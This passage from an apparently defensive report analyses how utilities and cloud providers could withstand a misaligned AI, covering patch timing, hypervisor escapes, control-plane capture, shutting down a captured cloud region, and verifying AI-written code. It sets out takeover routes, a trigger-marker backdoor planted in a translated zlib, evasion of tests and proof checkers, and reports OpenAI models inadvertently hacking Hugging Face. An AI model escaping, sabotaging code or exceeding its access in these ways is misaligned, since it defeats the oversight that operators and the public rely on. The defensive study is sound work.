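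North American grid rules allow such delays. The CIP-007-6 standard requires grid companies to evaluate newly released security patches at least once every 35 days, as Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* explains. They then have 35 days to install each relevant patch or adopt a mitigation plan, which ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) describes as a series of actions to reduce the risk in the meantime. If a patch comes out just after an evaluation, a company can therefore take 70 days to install it without breaking the rule. With a mitigation plan it can take longer, and its own senior manager can approve an extension.

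NERC's standard *CIP-007-6* exempts companies with no high- or medium-impact systems. A commentary on Energy Central criticises the standard for ignoring how dangerous each flaw is, and so making staff spend time on patches that barely matter. CISA's June 2026 directive to federal agencies does rank flaws by danger. It allows three days to fix the worst, according to Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

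### How many flaws are open at once

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that 12 exploitable flaws a year turn up at random in one company's systems, and that each has the same exposure window. The flaws open today are the ones that turned up within the last window. With a 90-day window, the average number open is:

12 × 90/365 = 2.96

When events arrive independently at a steady rate, the chance of finding none is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the average number of events. Here that is e^−2.96, or about 5%.

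| Exposure window | Average number of flaws open | Chance that none is open |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2.96 | 5% |
| 43 days | 1.41 | 24% |
| 7 days | 0.23 | 79% |
| 3 days | 0.10 | 91% |

The 79% applies only to an attacker who tries on one particular day, and an attacker with more time is more likely to find an open flaw. If a misaligned AI has 90 days to act before its developer replaces it, the chance that it never finds one is about 4%, because no flaw could turn up during those 90 days or in the week before. Patching within a week helps against such an attacker only if it needs more than a week to exploit a new flaw.

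A rise in the number of flaws can also cancel out faster patching. If AI found ten times as many exploitable flaws a year, a 7-day window would leave 2.3 open on average, nearly as many as a 90-day window leaves in the first row.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a patch was available. In 2018, they began 63 days after a patch was available, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

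VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, has less alarming figures. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 29% in 2025.

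The two companies measure different things. Mandiant's figure is an average, so a few flaws that spies used secretly for months can pull it below zero, but they would hardly change a median. Together, the figures suggest that patching within a week would fix many flaws before attackers exploit them, but that no patching schedule would be fast enough for about a quarter of exploited flaws. Both companies can count only exploitation that somebody noticed, so their figures might miss attacks by a careful AI.

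A patch also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Kutscher describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90 days. After patching a gateway that attackers were already exploiting, staff should therefore search for signs of an earlier break-in, which requires old logs.

### What AI systems found

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, tested whether AI systems could find and repair flaws by themselves. In the final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws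 that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is the cost of each successful submission, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. This is still cheap, even with seven teams duplicating each other's work. But all 11 patches for real flaws were in Java code, and C is more common in industrial equipment.

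Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows what a well-staffed project can do with a stronger model. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the model with 271 of the 423, including 180 that Mozilla rated high severity. One of the bugs Mozilla described had been in the code for 20 years.

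Mozilla ran many copies of the model on separate temporary machines and assigned each one a file. It essentially told each copy that the file contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test that triggered it. Running the tests filtered out false alarms, which had made Mozilla's earlier experiments with AI impractical. People then removed duplicates, judged how serious each bug was and checked the repairs. More than 100 people contributed code.

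Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within weeks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations were joining, including some in power and water. DARPA instead had the finalists in its competition release their systems as free software.

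Utilities have been slow to use such tools. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations in 2026, and one of its researchers told Cybersecurity Dive that red tape was the biggest obstacle. But by March 2026 the finalists had also found 83 flaws in more than 30 widely used projects, including Linux. Manufacturers build many such projects into their devices, so a utility can benefit without an agreement of its own if the manufacturer passes on the fix.

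### How many flaws got fixed

Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source projects. The Decoder (2026) recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic updated them in November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
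| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, clearing the 4,458 remaining reports would take almost four years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many reports were recent and some will turn out to be wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this review.

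The shortage is mostly of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-reporting programmes, such as the one for the widely used download tool curl, to backlogs. Companies that scan their own code do better. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

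Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data fishy and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed record showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Five reports about curl yielded one real vulnerability.

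Anthropic has since corrected some of the totals. Three fell in November because many reports were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The exact share of flaws fixed is therefore uncertain, but none of these corrections would bring it close to a majority. "Patched" here means only that the maintainers had released a fix. Manufacturers may not have built it into their firmware yet, and utilities may not have installed it.

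### Whether defenders can win by scanning first

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues that defenders can now win decisively. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single flaw that automated tools would miss. If AI can find such flaws with little effort, that advantage shrinks. A program contains a finite number of flaws, so its developers could eventually find them all.

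Galois draws the opposite lesson from the same Firefox fixes. It expects defenders to lose a race between bug-finding models, because they have to find every flaw while attackers need only one good one. It recommends formal verification, which it sells. Justin Cappos and Evan Johnson, computer scientists with less obvious commercial interest, reach a similar conclusion. NYU's *With $1 Cyberattacks on the Rise, Durable Defenses Pay Off* summarises their argument that automated patching alone cannot counter AI attacks costing under a dollar. They favour memory-safe languages, formal verification and sandboxing, which confines a program so that a break-in does not spread.

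Galois overstates how much one flaw gives an attacker. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the computer. Attacks also did not surge in the first half of 2026. Garrity counted about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had risen 45% in six months. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI.

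But the Firefox results also count against Mozilla's optimism. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already scanned the browser, which led to 22 fixes in version 148. Two versions later, Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws. Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, but the first scan did not find them. A misaligned AI might be its developer's newest internal model, and defenders would then be scanning with a weaker one.

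Flaws are also finite only while the code stays the same, and programmers add new code every day. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written programs, and the bugs in them, could become too complex for people to understand.

Some of the best evidence for Cappos and Johnson's argument comes from Mozilla's logs. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by altering templates that its more privileged code relies on. Instead of fixing each escape separately, Mozilla changed the design to lock these templates, which stopped the whole family of attacks, including any that nobody had reported yet. The logs show that the AI tried this route many times and failed.

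Scanning code before attackers do is still worthwhile, because utilities will depend on old code for years and criminals will scan it anyway. Scanning is most likely to work on small programs that rarely change, such as the message parser in a gateway. These programs are also the easiest to formally verify, and a proof holds even if the attacker has a stronger model than the defender.

### When the update is the danger

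Installing patches within days means trusting a supplier's updates almost immediately. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers exploited customers' trust in SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software manages networks. They tampered with the system that built Orion from its source code, so SolarWinds signed and distributed updates containing a backdoor. About 18,000 customers installed them. The attackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies.

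Waiting a week before installing would not have helped, because the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and nobody exposed it for about nine months. Reviewing Orion's source code would not have revealed it either. Independent builds might have, because a second team compiling the same source code would have got a different program. Firewalls that stopped the Orion server from contacting unknown internet addresses kept the attackers from using the backdoor. A misaligned AI seeking control would gain more from compromising a supplier like this than from exploiting most code flaws.

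On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

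CrowdStrike had sent the update to everyone at once. Some customers had chosen to stay one version behind as a precaution, but that setting did not cover this type of update. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed roughly 85,000. A staged release like this leaves machines exposed for hours or a day longer, which is worthwhile even for an urgent patch, although it would not catch a backdoor that stays dormant through the early stages.

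The water company can apply the same idea on a smaller scale. It can test an urgent gateway patch on a spare device and install it within days, because the gateway is exposed to the internet. It should update the two pump controllers on different days and keep the old firmware ready to reinstall. If the gateway and the network's internal barriers keep attackers away from the controllers, the controller patches can usually wait for planned maintenance. Some old controllers will never get a patch and need other protection.

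## Protecting the software that runs cloud data centres

The AI that schedules the pumps for the hilltop tank may well run on a rented machine in a cloud, where the water company cannot inspect or patch most of the software. The cloud provider also sells computing time to strangers and runs whatever programs they bring, whereas a grid company tries to keep strangers off its control network. A misaligned AI could therefore start inside the data centre, as a customer's ordinary program or as an agent authorised to use a customer's account.

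### What an AI would gain at each layer

Suppose an engineer at the water company wants a second machine for the scheduler. The engineer logs in, and an identity system issues a token, a digitally signed pass that identifies the engineer. The control plane checks the request against the company's access policy and picks a server with spare capacity. That server's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, starts a new one, perhaps alongside another customer's. The hypervisor relies on the server's processor and its firmware.

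| Layer | What an AI would gain by capturing it |
|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | A hiding place that survives when staff reinstall everything else |
| Hypervisor | The data and passwords of every customer on that server |
| Control plane | Command of many servers at once, including chips on which to run more copies of itself |
| Accounts | Whatever the account's owner may do, without exploiting any flaw |

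### Escaping from a rented machine

A hypervisor should prevent a virtual machine, called a guest, from reading the memory of its physical host or of other guests. Researchers broke this separation several times in 2026. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes how researchers used a virtual machine rented from DigitalOcean to read about 127 gigabytes of the host's memory, which can include other customers' data on a shared server. They also altered the host's memory on a server of their own.

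The flaw was in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Programmers had introduced it in 2022 while fixing a different security flaw, and nobody noticed for almost four years. KVM's maintainers learned of it on 21 October, merged a fix on 2 November and released corrected versions on 17 November. Changes to Linux are normally public once merged, so an attacker may have had 15 days to study the fix. The flaw was in a feature that lets customers run one virtual machine inside another, and many other providers were safe because they had not turned that feature on. Nobody has published a way to tell whether an attacker used the flaw in the past, so victims might not have noticed a successful escape.

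Providers try to reduce such flaws by making hypervisors small. Vercel, whose cloud runs customers' code, including code written by AI agents, uses Firecracker, a hypervisor kept deliberately small. In August it offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes (Lagonsin, *Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape*, 2026). Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai read host memory from Vercel's live service, and took full control of a host on his own machines. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) quotes him as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol was the "primary reasoning engine", while people directed the work and checked the results. The flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, outside Firecracker, so a small hypervisor gives limited protection if it runs on a large operating system.

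Amazon's Nitro design moves networking and storage onto separate cards, so the main processor runs less code that a guest virtual machine could attack. Customers can also rent whole servers to avoid sharing hardware with others.

A flaw called Januscape, disclosed in July, had been in KVM for 16 years, according to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*. In September, researchers reported another KVM flaw, on servers with ARM processors. In November, The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write* (2026) reported two flaws in Xen, another hypervisor, that let one guest read and change the memory of others.

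Criminals are not known to have used the DigitalOcean or Vercel flaws. Outsiders can't exploit either one without first running code inside a guest, but a misaligned AI running as a customer's workload would meet that condition from the start. The rewards paid for finding escapes suggest that escapes are affordable. Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), and Vercel reportedly paid $50,000 for Yibelo's. Each escape captures only one server, but an AI could rent many cheap machines and search the memory of other guests on the same servers for passwords that give wider access.

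### Firmware and protected memory

Firmware starts a server before any other software runs. Providers protect it with a chip on the server that holds a public key and blocks firmware the maker did not sign. Many servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the server off or reinstall its software. In June 2025, CISA added a login bypass in widely used software for these controllers to its list of flaws that attackers already exploit. Providers should therefore keep the controllers on a network that no customer can reach.

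Some processors also encrypt each virtual machine's memory, so that even a captured hypervisor cannot read it. The processor can then issue an attestation report, a signed statement of what software the machine started with, which a customer checks before sending any secrets. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on AMD's version of this protection. Both let a malicious host steal data, and Mior could also change the protected memory and forge the report. A forged report is especially dangerous because it would lead the customer to send passwords to an unsafe machine.

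Some fixes at this level depend on the customer. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that customers had to patch their operating systems and stop and restart their virtual machines. A utility that never restarted the virtual machine running its scheduler would stay exposed.

Another drawback of encrypted memory is that if a customer's program is a misaligned AI, encryption hides it from the provider as effectively as it hides a bank's records. The provider could still monitor network traffic and power use, but could no longer inspect the program itself.

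### The control plane and the accounts that command it

An attacker who captures the control plane does not need to escape from servers one by one. Many companies use VMware's vCenter as the control plane for their private clouds. Arghire (2026) reports in *VMware Updates Patch Critical ESX, vCenter Vulnerabilities* that in November 2026 VMware patched a critical login bypass in vCenter, along with flaws that could let an attacker run code on the servers vCenter manages.

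Identity systems have failed on a larger scale. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge authentication tokens and read email at about 22 organisations. The US State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written for unusual mailbox access. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. In 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID identity service that could have let him act as an administrator of almost any customer organisation. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and found no sign of abuse.

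**Short-lived credentials.** Providers can issue credentials that expire after, say, 15 minutes, so one copied from an old file is useless. They give little protection against an intruder who still controls the machine that receives them, or against a misaligned agent with a legitimate login, because both keep getting new ones.

**Two-person approval.** A provider can require a second person to approve dangerous actions, such as replacing the hypervisor on thousands of servers. This works best when approval requests are rare. If an AI agent sends 200 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review properly, the approver needs almost seven hours, and will probably start approving requests without checking them. An attacker who has captured the control plane can also bypass the rule if the control plane enforces it. For the few most dangerous actions, the second approval should therefore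 come from separate hardware.

An agent that deploys software or adjusts machines needs permission to do so, and even a perfect hypervisor would not restrict what that permission allows. The water company could let its scheduler read tank levels and propose set points, but not create machines or accounts. AI developers need similar limits on the models they run themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

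### Amazon's automated proofs

Access policies are hard to check by eye, because a large company may have thousands of them. Amazon built a tool called Zelkova that translates each policy into logic. Suppose an administrator wants all staff except one contractor to read the pump records, and writes:

```
allow read   if requester ≠ contractor
```

The administrator tests it with an employee, who gets in, and the contractor, who does not. Zelkova instead treats the question as a formula:

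is there a request r such that allowed(r) and outsider(r)?

A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, immediately finds that a request from any stranger on the internet other than the contractor makes this one true. The corrected policy also requires the requester to belong to the company, and the solver then shows that no possible request makes the formula true.

Amazon uses this method to detect and block public access to its S3 storage service. Neha Rungta, a computer scientist at Amazon, reported in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) that the method handles a billion queries a day. Customers don't have to write proofs, which helps explain why it spread more widely than other formal methods.

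Even a correct access policy can fail if the software that enforces it has a bug. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) describes how Amazon replaced its enforcement software with a version proved to match its specification. The new version handles about a billion requests a second.

For the storage itself, Amazon chose a less laborious method. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt and colleagues, 2021) covers more than 40,000 lines of Rust that store customers' data. Engineers wrote a much simpler model of what the code should do, generated random sequences of operations and crashes, and compared the code's results with the model's. This testing stopped 16 problems from reaching customers, but it doesn't prove that the code is correct.

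In December 2025, Amazon announced a small, formally verified component for its newest servers that keeps virtual machines apart. The DigitalOcean flaw shows why this isolation is a good target for verification, although any such proof can omit a property that matters.

These proofs cannot show that a permitted user is trustworthy. If the policy lets an AI agent delete the pump records, Zelkova will correctly report that no outsider can delete them, but the agent still can.

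### Weaknesses in the cryptography itself

Signed firmware and login tokens each depend on a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one or forge a signature some other way.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so rewriting the code would not remove them. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. They are withholding their methods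 and did not name the affected algorithms.

It is therefore unclear whether anyone could use the findings to forge a signature. But the companies recommend moving to the post-quantum standards, which replace methods for signing and for agreeing on secret keys, so the weaknesses are probably in one or both. In the worst case, an attacker could sign malicious firmware that every server of one model would accept. It could also forge a token, as the hackers did in 2023, but without first stealing a key. Amazon's verified authorisation software would not stop this, because it would correctly apply the permissions of whoever the attacker was impersonating.

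Login systems are easier to fix because the provider can change the software and keys centrally. NSA (2026) warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys a device relies on at startup, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Large cloud providers typically replace servers after five or six years, but a programmable logic controller (PLC) bought today with the old cryptography could still be in use in 2040.

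Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government has brought its deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to find out their cloud provider's plans, which a small water company can do by sending one email.

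The post-quantum standards may eventually need replacing too. In separate research, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the attack needs far more computation than older ones, which are already impractical. They recommend continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. If a server required signatures from two such schemes on every update, an attacker would have to forge both.

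Finding the weaknesses early gives defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the results, but a misaligned model of similar ability might find the same weaknesses and not report them. A forged signature would pass every ordinary check, so providers could look for forgeries by comparing each installed firmware file with a separate record of what the maker released, and each login with a record of the tokens the identity system issued.

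### The October 2025 Amazon outage

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 was an accident, but it showed how much can depend on one shared service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, where Amazon updates DynamoDB's entries automatically. In the Northern Virginia region, one copy of the updating program ran unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the entry.

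Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours. By then the system that manages Amazon's servers had fallen so far behind that it could not catch up, and Amazon had no established procedure for recovering it. New virtual machines did not start normally again until 14 hours after the fault began. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), an outside measurement, puts the whole disruption at more than 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the affected services.

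The fault also prevented customers of one Amazon database service from using their normal logins in any region for about an hour and a half, because the service checked those logins in Virginia. Providers can reduce this risk by making each region work without the others, but the October outage shows that hidden dependencies can easily remain.

An AI that controlled such an updating program could disrupt thousands of companies without attacking them individually. It would need much more to gain lasting control, because an empty directory entry is easy to notice.

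### Who could switch off a captured cloud

Virtual machines that were already running when the Amazon outage began kept running, which was good for customers but would be bad for anyone trying to stop a misaligned AI. Some customers could not sign in, and for almost three hours they could not open a support case. AWS explains that its servers had to reconnect to the management system before the state of their virtual machines could change, so an order to stop a machine might not have taken effect until then.

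If an attacker had captured the control plane, the owner's "stop" button would be useless, and the provider's staff would have to act through the management controllers or by hand. They could unplug the network fibres, which would isolate the AI without damaging the data. They could also open the breakers that feed the servers. Cutting only the grid supply would not be enough, because the backup generators would keep the servers powered. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, but it usually covers one room, and a cloud region can occupy dozens of buildings.

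Getting to the equipment can be difficult too. In October 2021 a mistaken command disconnected Facebook's data centres from each other and from the internet. The failure also disabled the separate network that engineers would have used for repairs, so Facebook had to send people to the sites. According to Facebook, strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook was offline for about six hours, even though nobody was resisting the repair.

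The large cloud providers do not appear to publish any rehearsed plan for disconnecting a whole region if its control plane blocks the attempt. A credible plan would need doors that open with metal keys, phones that do not depend on the cloud, and named people with authority to cut off hospitals and banks along with the AI. Staff could practise on one building at a time, after moving its customers' workloads elsewhere. In a real emergency, they would have to act before the AI copied itself to another provider, because cutting power to the first provider's data centres would not stop the copy.

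## Checking security code written by an AI that may be misaligned

AI now does much of the work of rewriting old code, proving it correct and finding its flaws. If that AI is misaligned, it could leave an opening for itself in the gateway that protects the hilltop tank, or do the job badly. Nobody can read millions of lines carefully enough to rule this out, but people can check some kinds of work without trusting the AI that did it.

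### The objection to Buterin's plan

Buterin expects defenders with good AI tools to hold off a hostile superintelligence. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He argued that the best AIs in the AI 2027 scenario are all allied and would build the defences. They could fail to produce a defence that could block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

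Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replied that holding back would be risky for the AI, because a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive projects and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could visibly fund many projects and leave out only those that would stop it, and that people would never agree on what the omissions meant. His argument is persuasive about the choice of projects but less so about a single gateway, because engineers can write down in advance what the gateway has to do.

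In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis argued that people cannot make a real deal with a superintelligence. Ruthenis expects that if they asked it for tools to verify that it was keeping its side, the tools would be "poisoned in some manner", even if they came with mathematical proofs. The AI would design them to exploit bugs in the programs that check proofs, or to mislead people about what the tools do.

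### A planted fault in a translated library

Suppose the gateway's manufacturer asks an AI to translate the compression library zlib, which the gateway uses to unpack firmware updates. Claude's lean-zip is a real translation of zlib, but the sabotage here is invented. The AI adds a hidden condition:

```
if the file contains a secret marker    then return the program hidden in its header
otherwise                               unpack the file normally
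```

An update could then look harmless when reviewers unpack it with the old zlib, yet install a different program on the gateway.

Engineers can start with the usual check, comparing the outputs of the old and new versions of the code. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how Runtime Verification did this after using AI to translate a part of Linux that reads data from USB cameras into Rust. After the engineers fixed one mismatch, the versions agreed in all 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the possible steps from one piece of code to the next.

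This method finds accidental bugs well but is poor at finding sabotage. Suppose an AI plants a bug that only a particular 16-byte marker triggers. A random guess at the marker has less than one chance in a trillion trillion trillion of being right, so even the 105 million test runs on lean-zip would almost certainly have missed the bug. Some testing tools can copy such a marker out of the program, but the AI could prevent this by storing only a hash of it. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) warns that a determined adversary can study the tests and plant bugs that evade them.

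The code that the tests never reached is a better clue. It would contain the second half of the hidden condition, and a reviewer could demand an explanation for every untested line. The AI would then have to disguise the sabotage as code that runs on ordinary inputs.

Comparison also misses any fault that both versions share. In the camera code, both versions calculated the same wrong buffer size because a multiplication could produce a number too big to store. An implementation written from the published file format, not from the old code, would be less likely to repeat such a mistake. The manufacturer could have another company's AI write one, although Demski points out that AI companies train their models with similar methods and data.

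**Proving the new version.** A proof covers every input that its theorem describes, so the AI cannot evade it by making the code misbehave only on a rare one. But lean-zip's main theorem alone would not expose the marker, because it covers only files that the compressor produces, and none of those would contain the marker.

The manufacturer needs a stronger theorem: for every possible file, the new unpacking program gives the same result as a slow, simple one that people can read. De Moura recommends using such simple programs as specifications. This theorem is false for the sabotaged version, so the AI could not prove it without getting the proof checker to accept an invalid proof.

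### Can an AI deceive a proof checker?

Proof checkers are easier to trust than the software they protect because their essential part, the kernel, can be very small. De Moura puts it at a few thousand lines of code, which don't include the AI or any of its tools.

A complete record of the proof also helps, because a second checker can examine it. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) describes an alternative design from the 1970s that saved memory by keeping the theorems and discarding the proof steps. For work by an untrusted author, the full record is worth storing despite the extra memory it uses.

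In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker.

De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* traces this to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made it wrongly accept the sort of expression the proof had there. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the report, and a fix for nanoda's bug already existed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

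The first half of Ruthenis's prediction is realistic, because an AI-assisted proof has already exploited flaws in two checkers at once. But the proof needed both flaws, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Each additional checker makes such an attack harder, especially if the manufacturer chooses the checkers after receiving the proof, so that the AI cannot tailor the proof to them.

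The checkers have to be independent. One checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmers had adapted that part of its code from the kernel. The project is still useful because its developers are also proving parts of the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one bug that could let a false proof through.

A small kernel does not protect people who rely on the software around it. In September, Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean still marked with blue ticks. The proof exploited a flaw in a function for cutting up text, which is outside the kernel. The researchers had found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

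An AI can also mislead the person reading the theorem without attacking the checker. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, redefined the plus sign to mean multiplication and proved that "1 + 0 = 0". The proof was valid, and the official tools Rute tried accepted it.

Lean's developers now classify unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For these they recommend Comparator, which takes the theorem from the person who wants it proved and checks that the submitted proof establishes that theorem. Comparator catches Rute's trick because the two plus signs have different definitions. It can also run nanoda as a second checker, according to Lean's *Comparator* page. The second checker matters because the Collatz bug could get past Comparator when it used only Lean's own kernel (Lean, 2026).

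### From the source code to the installed program

A proof about zlib's source code does not protect the gateway if an AI that runs the manufacturer's build server inserts the marker while compiling the code. Reproducible builds can reveal this tampering. The manufacturer removes sources of variation, such as timestamps, so that the same source code always produces an identical file. A second team then builds the program on its own computers and compares the two files bit by bit.

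Reproducible builds are already practical on a large scale. In May 2026 Debian, a widely used version of Linux, began blocking new packages that a second build cannot reproduce (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98% of packages already passed. Gevers (2026), who made Debian's announcement, said there would be some exceptions.

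However, if the marker is in the source code, both builds will contain it. If the two teams use the same compiler, both builds will also contain anything the compiler adds.

**Thompson's attack.** *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, hid an attack in a compiler. When the altered compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that only he knew. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added both alterations again. He could then delete both alterations from the source code, and the attack would survive. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson tried it on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed.

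Wheeler's remedy uses an outside compiler that is unlikely to contain the same attack. For a compiler that normally compiles itself, the steps are:

```
trial  := the suspect compiler's source code, compiled with the outside compiler
result := the suspect compiler's source code, compiled with trial
compare result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit
```

The trial version will not match the suspect compiler, because different compilers translate the same code differently. But if the suspect does only what its source code specifies, both should behave the same way and produce the same file when they compile that source code. Thompson's compiler would have failed this comparison, because it contained instructions for adding passwords that the trial version's output would lack. The method works only if the suspect compiler gives the same output every time it compiles the same code.

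Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is used throughout industry, and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

The outside compiler can be slow and lack most features, as long as it can compile the suspect compiler's source code. A defender worried about AI could use a compiler archived before AI could write compilers. An AI could not have tampered with that copy unless it had gained access to the archive.

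A match means only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which may itself be malicious. On a web page about the method, Wheeler also warns that the hardware could be corrupt. Researchers have designed a way to sabotage a processor by adding as little as one logic gate. Comparing two chips is also much harder than comparing two files.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression programs included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for more than two years and gained the authority to publish releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor into the SSH remote-login service.

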